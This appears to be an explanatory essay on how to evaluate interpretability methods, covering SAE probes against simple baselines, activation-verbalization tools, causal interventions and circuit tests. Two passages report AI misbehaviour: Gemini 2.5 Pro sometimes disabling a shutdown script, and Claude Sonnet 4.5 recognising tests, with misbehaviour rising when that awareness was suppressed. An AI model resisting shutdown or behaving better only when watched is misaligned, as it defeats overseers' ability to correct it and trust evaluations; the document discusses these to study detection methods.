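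added information = score with both − score with the baseline alone

If people combine the two methods well, the added information is at least as large as the gain, because they could always ignore the worse method. So the tool can be useful even though its gain is −10. But it shouldn't get credit for all 15 extra behaviours, because a second person reading the same transcripts might have found 10 of the 30 that the first one missed. Two readers would then find 80 behaviours and one reader with the tool would find 85, so the tool adds only five more than a second reader would.

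Information theory offers a more exact definition. Let Y be the right answer, B the baseline's output and M the method's output, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains, in bits. The method then adds

I(Y; M | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, M)

This is zero if someone who already has the baseline's output learns nothing more about the answer from the method.

An SAE computes its output from the activations alone, so if B is the full list of activations, the formula gives exactly zero, however good the SAE is. The SAE can still help, because people can't use activations perfectly. With only a few labelled examples, a probe that takes thousands of raw activations as input may fit accidental patterns, while an SAE might already have a single direction that matches the concept.

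### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this hope in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their ordinary probes read the activation at the end of each text, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they ran the same activation through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 directions whose activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on those.

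The "quiver of arrows" comparison involves two hypothetical practitioners. For each dataset, the first trains five ordinary types of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures its AUROC on separate test data. The second does the same but can also choose SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, the second practitioner should do better on average.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score fell slightly. This did not surprise the researchers, because ordinary probes do well when data are plentiful. They then made the task harder by cutting the training examples to as few as two, making "yes" examples as rare as 5%, flipping up to half of the labels, and testing probes on altered texts such as translations. SAE probes gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions. Validation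 data would have been misleading for flipped labels and altered texts, so there the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with an ordinary one.

One SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Someone who had seen only the English results might have thought the direction represented the idea of a living room.

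The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look good. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text instead of its last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their SAE probes the whole text but left the ordinary probes with only the last word, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the words, so most of the apparent improvement had come from using more of the text rather than from the SAE.

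The quiver selects only one probe for each dataset, so it would miss an SAE probe that performs worse than an ordinary probe but would improve results when averaged with it.

SAEs may also have an advantage in discovery. In a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, one SAE direction seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled "grammatical". The labels often turned out to be wrong. A vote by three language models differed from the labels on a quarter of 1,000 sentences. The researchers later found the same errors with an ordinary probe. They count this as a tie, but they already knew what to look for when they tried the probe. The SAE direction was also considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. A fairer test of discovery would give the dataset to separate teams, some with SAEs and some with ordinary probes.

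### What a fair comparison requires

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many more methods on two tasks. They took concepts from published labels of SAE directions, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. In the detection task, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. In the steering task, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

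3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 gets a combined score of 0, though the ordinary average of those ratings is 1.33. So a method can't score well by producing answers that are full of the concept but ignore the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
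| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE direction with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, which here just means telling the model to include the concept, was far better at steering than any direction in the table. The difference between average activations, one of the simplest directions to compute, beat the SAE on both tasks. The linear probe was almost the best at detection but one of the worst at steering, so success at one task needn't carry over to the other.

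The detection results depend heavily on the data each method gets. The probe and the difference of averages used 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the SAE direction came with an automatically written label. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the SAE direction, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. So the SAE usually contained a good direction for detecting the concept, but the published label pointed to the wrong one. Using the examples didn't improve the SAE's steering.

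A fair comparison also gives each method the same tuning effort. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, partly because it used one steering strength for all directions. In the AxBench paper, however, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best of 14 strengths separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE directions to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength for each. For several forums, these directions steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

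This rebuttal is weaker than it sounds. The LoRA score comes from different concepts and layers, and prompting scored higher on the new concepts too, perhaps because their labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected concepts that their SAEs matched well. Their results are good evidence that some SAE directions do what their labels say, since these directions nearly equalled prompting on the concept rating alone. But someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't choose a different one because the SAE matches it better.

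They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. A good prompt doesn't refute the claim that a direction carries the concept of baseball, but someone who only wants a poem about baseball is better off using the prompt. The choice of method also depends on access. People who can see only a model's text can't use a probe on its activations, even if the probe is slightly more accurate than methods that use the text.

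The comparison should also include the cost of each method. Each of Wu and colleagues' generated examples cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 500 concepts would cost less than $5. Training an SAE costs far more, but a single SAE provides thousands of directions, some of which may represent concepts that nobody has thought to list.

The baseline should also be the strongest that critics could reasonably propose. AxBench includes a classifier that uses only the word counts of a text, not the model's activations. It scored 0.914 on detection, while the best method scored 0.942. A language model wrote the positive examples with instructions to include the concept, so they probably contained words that gave the concept away. Without this baseline, readers might have taken the 0.942 as good evidence that the best method reads concepts inside the model.

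### Tools that put activations into words

A tool that describes activations in fluent English is even easier to overrate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two such tools report anything that a reader couldn't infer from the model's input. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model as the copy completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a copy to answer questions about the activations for a whole text.

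The questions came from earlier evaluations of these tools and asked, for example, which currency a country uses. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the baseline both answered 64% correctly on average. On Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%. Patchscopes scored only 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral, even though it gave one answer per layer and a question counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

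To see how a tool might succeed without reporting anything the model had worked out, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again got about 64% right. A tool could therefore succeed by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion.

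A better test uses facts that the model has learned and the tool hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave them attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained a model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the home country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a model on the shuffled versions, its accuracy fell to 3%. The tools' answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. In a third version, with fantasy names and attributes, both tools scored zero on every question.

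The scores of zero are evidence against the tools only if the facts were in the activations the tools received. The model could answer questions about its fantasy people, but in a related experiment an ordinary probe recovered their attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, even though it chose from at most ten possible answers, so these activations may have contained little information about them. The stereotyped answers are stronger evidence against the tools, because they contradicted what the model had learned.

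Newer tools face the same objection. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models on a wide variety of questions about activations. In their main example, a model playing Taboo has to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle reveals the word from its activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) nevertheless warns that text inversion makes these tools hard to evaluate.

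Taboo models help with this problem because their secret comes from training and isn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which three versions of one model, each trained on a different secret word, received the same text. The same tool produced a different answer for each, which text inversion can't explain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of its Taboo version and had a tool describe the difference. The subtraction should remove much of what both models take from the text, and the tool's descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

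These results are good evidence that the descriptions can depend on the model as well as the text. They don't show that the tools are the best way to find the word, because someone playing the game might guess it from the model's hints.

### Checking descriptions for invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural language autoencoder, tested whether its descriptions became more informative during training. They used five tasks, including classifying texts and inferring facts about a user. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five, so they use the tasks only to compare versions of their tool. Text inversion is a concern because the tool's training begins with summaries of the text that precedes each activation.

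Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also checked the descriptions for invented content by picking out claims about the input text and comparing them with the text. Many claims were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant through training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

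Readers can partly compensate for these errors by checking whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, since recurring claims were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to worsen the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for judging single claims. To check whether the descriptions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the tool probably relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

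Most of these checks work by comparing claims with the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model suspects or intends, the kind the tool is needed for. A theme might also recur across neighbouring words simply because it's in the text.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also increased unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of such details, possibly because they used different models or ways of measuring. The paper attributes part of the problem to a reward for reconstructing a single activation. Two descriptions can fit different ranges of possible activations that have the same average, and this reward scores them equally. A modified method that models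 the whole range kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

Another check is to change the activation and see whether the tool's answer changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts. The researchers keep the list, swap in a different activation and look at the new ranking. If the ranking stayed the same, it would have to come from the list or from the tool's biases.

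A tool that invents details can still be useful for generating hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, even before any plausible clue had appeared in the prompt. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The faulty data are much better evidence of the cause than the descriptions, but the researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look.

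### Practical tasks and simple methods first

Neel Nanda, the senior researcher on the SAE probing study, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have turned these lessons into a general approach, often called pragmatic interpretability. They spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, mostly trying to improve reconstruction. In 2025 they concluded that they had learned far more from tasks such as probing, and that the field was investing too much in SAEs.

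One recommended approach starts from a real goal, such as finding out whether a model's alarming behaviour has a harmless explanation. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should indicate progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

Researchers used simpler methods to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

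A proxy can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any deception that is more careful. Similarly, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

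Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge this danger. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, to test on different data, and to replace a proxy that no longer works. That is sensible, but it relies on somebody noticing the problem, and a gradual drift might not look as suspicious as a sudden fall to 0%. Teams would be safer with a second measure of the same goal that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

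Critics also object that usefulness is different from understanding. Prompting, for example, steers models very well but explains nothing about how they work. Some of these critics think major scientific advances come from curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have named a practical task for mechanics before inventing it. They fear that a field that rewards measurable progress will stop looking for deep explanations, as they believe AI research did when it turned from understanding thought to improving scores.

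Nanda's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and ask others to find it, or use an explanation to predict the result of a new experiment. The team also wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but recommends checking after a few weeks whether the work has led to anything testable. Others in the debate add that most progress comes in small steps, so reducing risk a little at a time is a reasonable aim.

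The pragmatic view seems right about methods whose developers promise practical help, because comparing these methods with a simple baseline can show that they don't provide it. The view is less convincing as a guide to basic research, because an explanation might take years to produce a good prediction, and a check after a few weeks can't distinguish it from one that never will.

### When losing to a baseline doesn't refute a method

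A claim about how a model works can be right even if a simpler method predicts the model's answers better. Suppose researchers work out roughly how a language model adds two numbers, and their account predicts 90% of its answers. A pocket calculator might predict 98%, but that wouldn't show that the model works like a calculator. To refute the researchers' account, someone would have to show that the model doesn't perform the steps the account describes, for example by changing one of those steps and finding that the answer stays the same.

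Developers may also expect the baseline to fail later. Reading a model's written reasoning often works well now, but it would work less well if future models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. A tool that reads activations might then be worth having even if it performs worse than the baseline today.

Researchers could use this defence for any method that loses to a baseline, so they need to test it. They can look for cases where the baseline already fails, or create them, as they did with the Taboo models, whose prompts don't contain the secret word. Success in these cases gives some reason to expect that a tool will keep working after the baseline stops. A tool that works only where reading the text works will probably fail when reading the text fails.

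A method's loss to a simpler one on a known concept is also little evidence of how well it discovers new concepts. Someone has to name a concept before looking for it with a probe or prompt, while SAEs and activation descriptions can suggest one that nobody had considered. Nanda's team still considers SAEs powerful for discovery, despite their poor results as probes. But there are simpler ways to discover concepts too, such as reading a lot of transcripts. A fair test would give people using each approach the same number of hours with an unfamiliar model and count how many of their suggestions independent experiments confirm.

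## What interventions on a network can establish

To test an account of how a model works, researchers have to change something inside the model, because even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a tiny network might take an input of 0 or 1, copy it into two internal nodes, A and B, and pass only B on to the output. A predicts the output perfectly, because both equal the input. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 leaves the output at 0.

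Setting an activation h by hand breaks its link with the input, so any resulting change in the output must come from h and not from something that influences both. Statisticians write p(y | h = v) for the probability of output y in runs where h happens to have the value v, and p(y | do(h = v)) for its probability when an experimenter sets h to v. These probabilities can differ if, for example, h and the output both copy the input but h does not affect the output. If half of all inputs are 1, the output is always 1 when h happens to be 1, but it is 1 only half the time when an experimenter sets h to 1.

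Even a real effect is usually an average, and Joshi and colleagues treat what would have happened in a single case as a separate question. Suppose that changing an activation raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 20% to 60%. That average doesn't show whether the change would have stopped a particular attack. Researchers can find out by rerunning the attack with the change, but the result holds only for that prompt.

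### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The first sets the component's activation to zero. The component may never produce a zero in normal use, so the model may fail just because its other parts receive an unfamiliar input. The second replaces the activation with one from a similar sentence. For example, one task asks GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Researchers can patch in the activation from a sentence in which the war starts in 1901. That activation is normal, but it doesn't carry the information that the answer has to be above 73.

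Researchers use such replacements to test circuits, which are parts of the network, usually small, that supposedly perform a task by themselves. A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task after they replace everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the model fails after they replace only the circuit. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other.

An interchange intervention tests a more detailed claim, that the network follows a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". One possible algorithm first checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test this, researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the result of the first step and replace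 them with those from a sentence in which the giver was named first. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi".

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[network(b, h ← h(s)) = algorithm(b, z ← z(s))]

The sum runs over n pairs of inputs, each with a base b and a source s. Here h stands for the chosen activations and z for the algorithm's intermediate result. The arrow means "replaced with its value for s", and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

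An IIA of 0.5 can be meaningless. If half of the source sentences have the same pattern as their base sentences, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a network that answers correctly and ignores every swap will score 0.5. The score is also an estimate, though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers typically report it without uncertainty. If 93 of 100 predictions are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.97, and the search for the right activations adds further uncertainty.

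### Letting the hypothesis choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, derives the test from the hypothesis. A hypothesis about a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter for some components. Researchers make every swap of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then check whether the model still performs as well.

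Suppose researchers hypothesize that one component of GPT-2 passes on only the last two digits of the starting year, and that another contributes nothing to the task. They replace the first component's activation with one from any sentence that has the same starting year, whether it is about a war or a voyage, and the second component's activation with one from any sentence at all. If performance drops, the model was using something the hypothesis left out, such as how long wars usually last.

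Causal scrubbing changes what shouldn't matter under a hypothesis and tests whether the answer stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention changes what should matter and tests for a predicted new answer. This makes it easy for a vague hypothesis to pass causal scrubbing. For example, the hypothesis that everything in a component matters allows no swaps there, so it can't fail. Researchers who report a good score therefore also need to state how much the hypothesis allowed them to replace. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two hypotheses that allow exactly the same swaps.

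### Pathways that do the same job

Researchers sometimes ablate a component that seemed important and find that the model behaves as before, because other components compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Even if ablating a component has no effect, that component may therefore still be producing the behaviour in normal use.

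Suppose a network takes the name of a city as input and repeats it. Two components, A and B, each carry the name to the output. According to one explanation, A determines the output unless it is inactive, in which case B does. The other explanation reverses their roles.

| Intervention when the input is Paris | Prediction if the output follows A | Prediction if the output follows B |
|---|---|---|
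| None | Paris | Paris |
| Silence A | Paris | Paris |
| Silence B | Paris | Paris |
| Silence both | Nothing | Nothing |
| Give A its activation for Rome | Rome | Paris |

Both explanations are consistent with the results of every possible ablation, so repeating the ablations with a thousand other cities wouldn't help distinguish them. The interchange intervention in the last row distinguishes them in one run.

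A question about a network is identifiable if the evidence researchers can gather singles out one answer. With ablations alone, they can't identify which component the output follows, but they can if they also swap activations between inputs. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows the difference.

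Identifiability depends on the exact question as well as the evidence. The effect of silencing A is identifiable here because anyone can measure it, and it is zero. Whether the name reaches the output through B is a different question, which that measurement can't settle.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Redundant pathways can hide a component's normal effect. Patching along a direction can also produce an effect that the direction doesn't normally have. Researchers often search for the direction that best controls the output, then replace only the part of an activation that lies along it. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that this replacement can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

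Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. The first is 1 for French cities and −1 for Italian ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0 in normal use. The activation h for Paris is then (1, 0), and the activation s for Rome is (−1, 0). Replacing the whole of h with s leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the output doesn't change. Now suppose the search picks the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and the researchers replace only the part of h along v:

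h + (v · s − v · h)v = (1, 0) − √2v = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, so the output changes. The direction v combines information that doesn't affect the output with a component that can change the output but stays constant when the model runs normally. The researchers might wrongly conclude from the changed output that the model stores the country along v and uses it. One warning sign is that replacing part of the activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it.

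Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a reply from Zhengxuan Wu and others, who use this kind of search. Wu's group argued, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control what the model does. This supports the claim that the direction can control the output, but not the claim that the model normally uses it.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

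Most searches assume that networks store concepts along straight directions. There is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way, so researchers might want to allow more flexible maps. They can use a reversible function φ to convert activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back into an activation with the inverse of φ.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs the task, with perfect IIA. The proof needs a few assumptions, which they consider reasonable, mainly that different inputs always lead to different activations and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then work like a lookup table, using the swapped coordinates to identify the two inputs and returning an activation that leads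 to the answer the algorithm predicts. A perfect score under these conditions is therefore not evidence of how the network works.

Their experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the mango task, and the maps still reached an IIA of 100%. For the version of Pythia with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and their scores followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

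The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. In a different task, comparing parts of an input, one of the three algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 50% even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues put this down to the map's limited capacity. More importantly, when the training and test sentences used different people's names, the flexible map scored badly on the test sentences. Anyone who reports a high IIA should therefore test the map on inputs whose names, or other details it could have memorised, did not appear in training. They should also try the same kind of map on a random network.

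These checks don't settle how flexible a map should be. Researchers who allow only linear maps are assuming something about how networks store information, which may be what they want to investigate. If they set no limit, some map will fit any hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because, in their data, the scores for those maps rose as the model learned, but they admit they can't justify this preference formally.

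### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested how bad the problem can get on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the two inputs aren't both 1, or it could check for each input whether it is the only 1.

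They tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that agreed with the activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it fitted. With just two of the many possible algorithms, they found 159 fits with a perfect IIA, including some for each. So interchange interventions, which separated the two explanations of the city network, did not single out an explanation here.

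As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm fits rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm fit. These are undercounts in some respects, because they exclude the largest circuits and any interpretation in which several neurons shared one logical step.

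XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs only four right answers to count as perfect, and a richer task might exclude more candidates. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations did fall, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can do such a count for a large language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would, which seems fair.

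### Testing published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested how well six previously published circuits meet the standards implied by the word "circuit". Two came from small models that researchers had built to carry out known programs, so the right circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were from GPT-2 small, one for the task with years and one for a version of the mango task. The other two were from very small models, one that continues repeated sequences and one that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

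Researchers can apply three strict tests to a proposed circuit. On individual examples, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often. After the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Finally, every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing relevant behind | Has no unnecessary connections |
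|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in circuits (two) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated sequences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Mango task | No | No | No |
| Years | No | No | No |

The success of the built-in circuits suggests that the tests measure the right things. Some of the failures are less serious than they look, because a circuit that was always very slightly worse than the model would lose every comparison and so fail the matching test. A circuit passes either of the first two tests if the data don't show a difference, so these tests are easy to pass when there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real difference, so the severity of these two tests is unknown.

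The two GPT-2 circuits imitated the full model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, so the researchers who found them had clearly found something. But about half of the connections in the circuit for years were dispensable, as were about 20% of those in the circuit for the mango task.

In the tests of necessity, replacing the whole model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, for both GPT-2 circuits. This happened when the replacements came from similar sentences, but not when the researchers set activations to zero. The size of an ablation effect can therefore depend heavily on what replaces the original activations. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of damage isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

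### Suppressing test-awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

These difficulties also affect the earlier result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour reportedly rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the relevant internal features responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model wrote much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour even when it doesn't mention them.

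Subtracting any large vector might damage the model and make it behave worse. The standard control is to subtract random vectors of the same length. If 20 random vectors all leave the rate of bad behavior at 0%, general damage is an unlikely explanation for a rise to 8%. If 8% is the largest rise among several awareness vectors, researchers should compare it with the largest rise among the same number of random vectors, as with null systems.

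However, a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so subtracting it may do very little. Subtracting meaningful directions unrelated to tests would be a stronger control.

Neither control can show that the researchers removed awareness of being tested rather than something else. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that some of the directions came from an SAE and others from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario is fictional or that it is real. One of the SAE directions was labelled "AI safety". Removing it might make the model think less about safety, and so behave worse, whether or not it still suspects a test. Removing random directions would leave the rate at 0% under this explanation too, so that result isn't evidence against it.

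Researchers could separate the two explanations by subtracting the same direction in situations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If subtracting it works by removing suspicion, behaviour should hardly change, because there should be little suspicion to remove. If it works by weakening the model's concern for safety, the model should misbehave more in these situations too.

The 8% also doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, where nobody subtracts directions from its activations. Transformer reports that the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even with its awareness suppressed.

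### One true algorithm or a useful account

Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. They would be right about the city network, since its output follows either A or B and one swap shows which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this realist view, but argues that realists need identifiability too, because the evidence has to single out the true algorithm. Better methods will help if they test the network in new ways, but a faster search for circuits that pass the same ablation test will only find more such circuits.

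In some cases there may be no further fact to find. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Similarly, if two accounts of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment on it could distinguish them.

Pragmatists, who judge an explanation by its usefulness, can accept several explanations at once. But explanations whose predictions have matched so far may differ under untested conditions. Suppose the city network's output follows A, but an engineer believes it follows B. That belief will fit the result of every ablation. But if A ever carries the wrong city, the engineer will correct B and the output will still be wrong.

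When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the one with the most explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which this preference leads to the wrong explanation. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour when B is set to 0, and B alone does so when A is set to 0. Someone who prefers the smallest circuit will reject the one that contains both, but can't use simplicity to choose between A and B because they play identical roles. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, although the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation with only A in the same way. Only the circuit that contains both predicts the output correctly in every case.

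A preference for simplicity is more useful for ruling out explanations that succeed only because they are flexible, such as a map that works like a lookup table, but it may still leave many candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler or sparser circuits didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

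*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. Naming an experiment that could distinguish between them would also help. Such an experiment is easy to find in a network with two components. But which pathways can replace others in a language model may change between prompts, so researchers may not know in advance which interventions to try.

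## Tests on models with a planted answer

Engineers understand the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, at every level from its transistors to the programs it runs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip, treating three video games as its behaviours. Because they knew how the chip works, they could check whether the methods found the right answer, which nobody can do for a brain and researchers can seldom do for a language model.

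One method was to remove transistors one at a time and see which games would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when removed, and another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do small, general jobs, such as part of an addition, so a researcher shouldn't conclude that any of them is specific to, say, Donkey Kong. The result probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

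The other methods gave similarly plausible results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct connection with it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed the chip's registers affecting its accumulator, but in one game it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. Some patterns in the overall activity matched the chip's clock. None of these results revealed the cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out each instruction.

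Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains, and they recorded only the start of each game. A task that repeated a single arithmetic operation might have made the removals more informative. But their results looked surprisingly like published results about brains, and without the known answer it would have been hard to tell how little those results explained.

### Three ways to arrange a known answer

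Researchers can do something similar with neural networks by writing the program first. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers then know the right answer for certain. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to turn such weights back into code. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same job as the original. But compiled weights are unusually tidy, so a tool that does well on them may depend on a tidiness that ordinary training doesn't produce. Researchers are also unlikely ever to compile a full language model.

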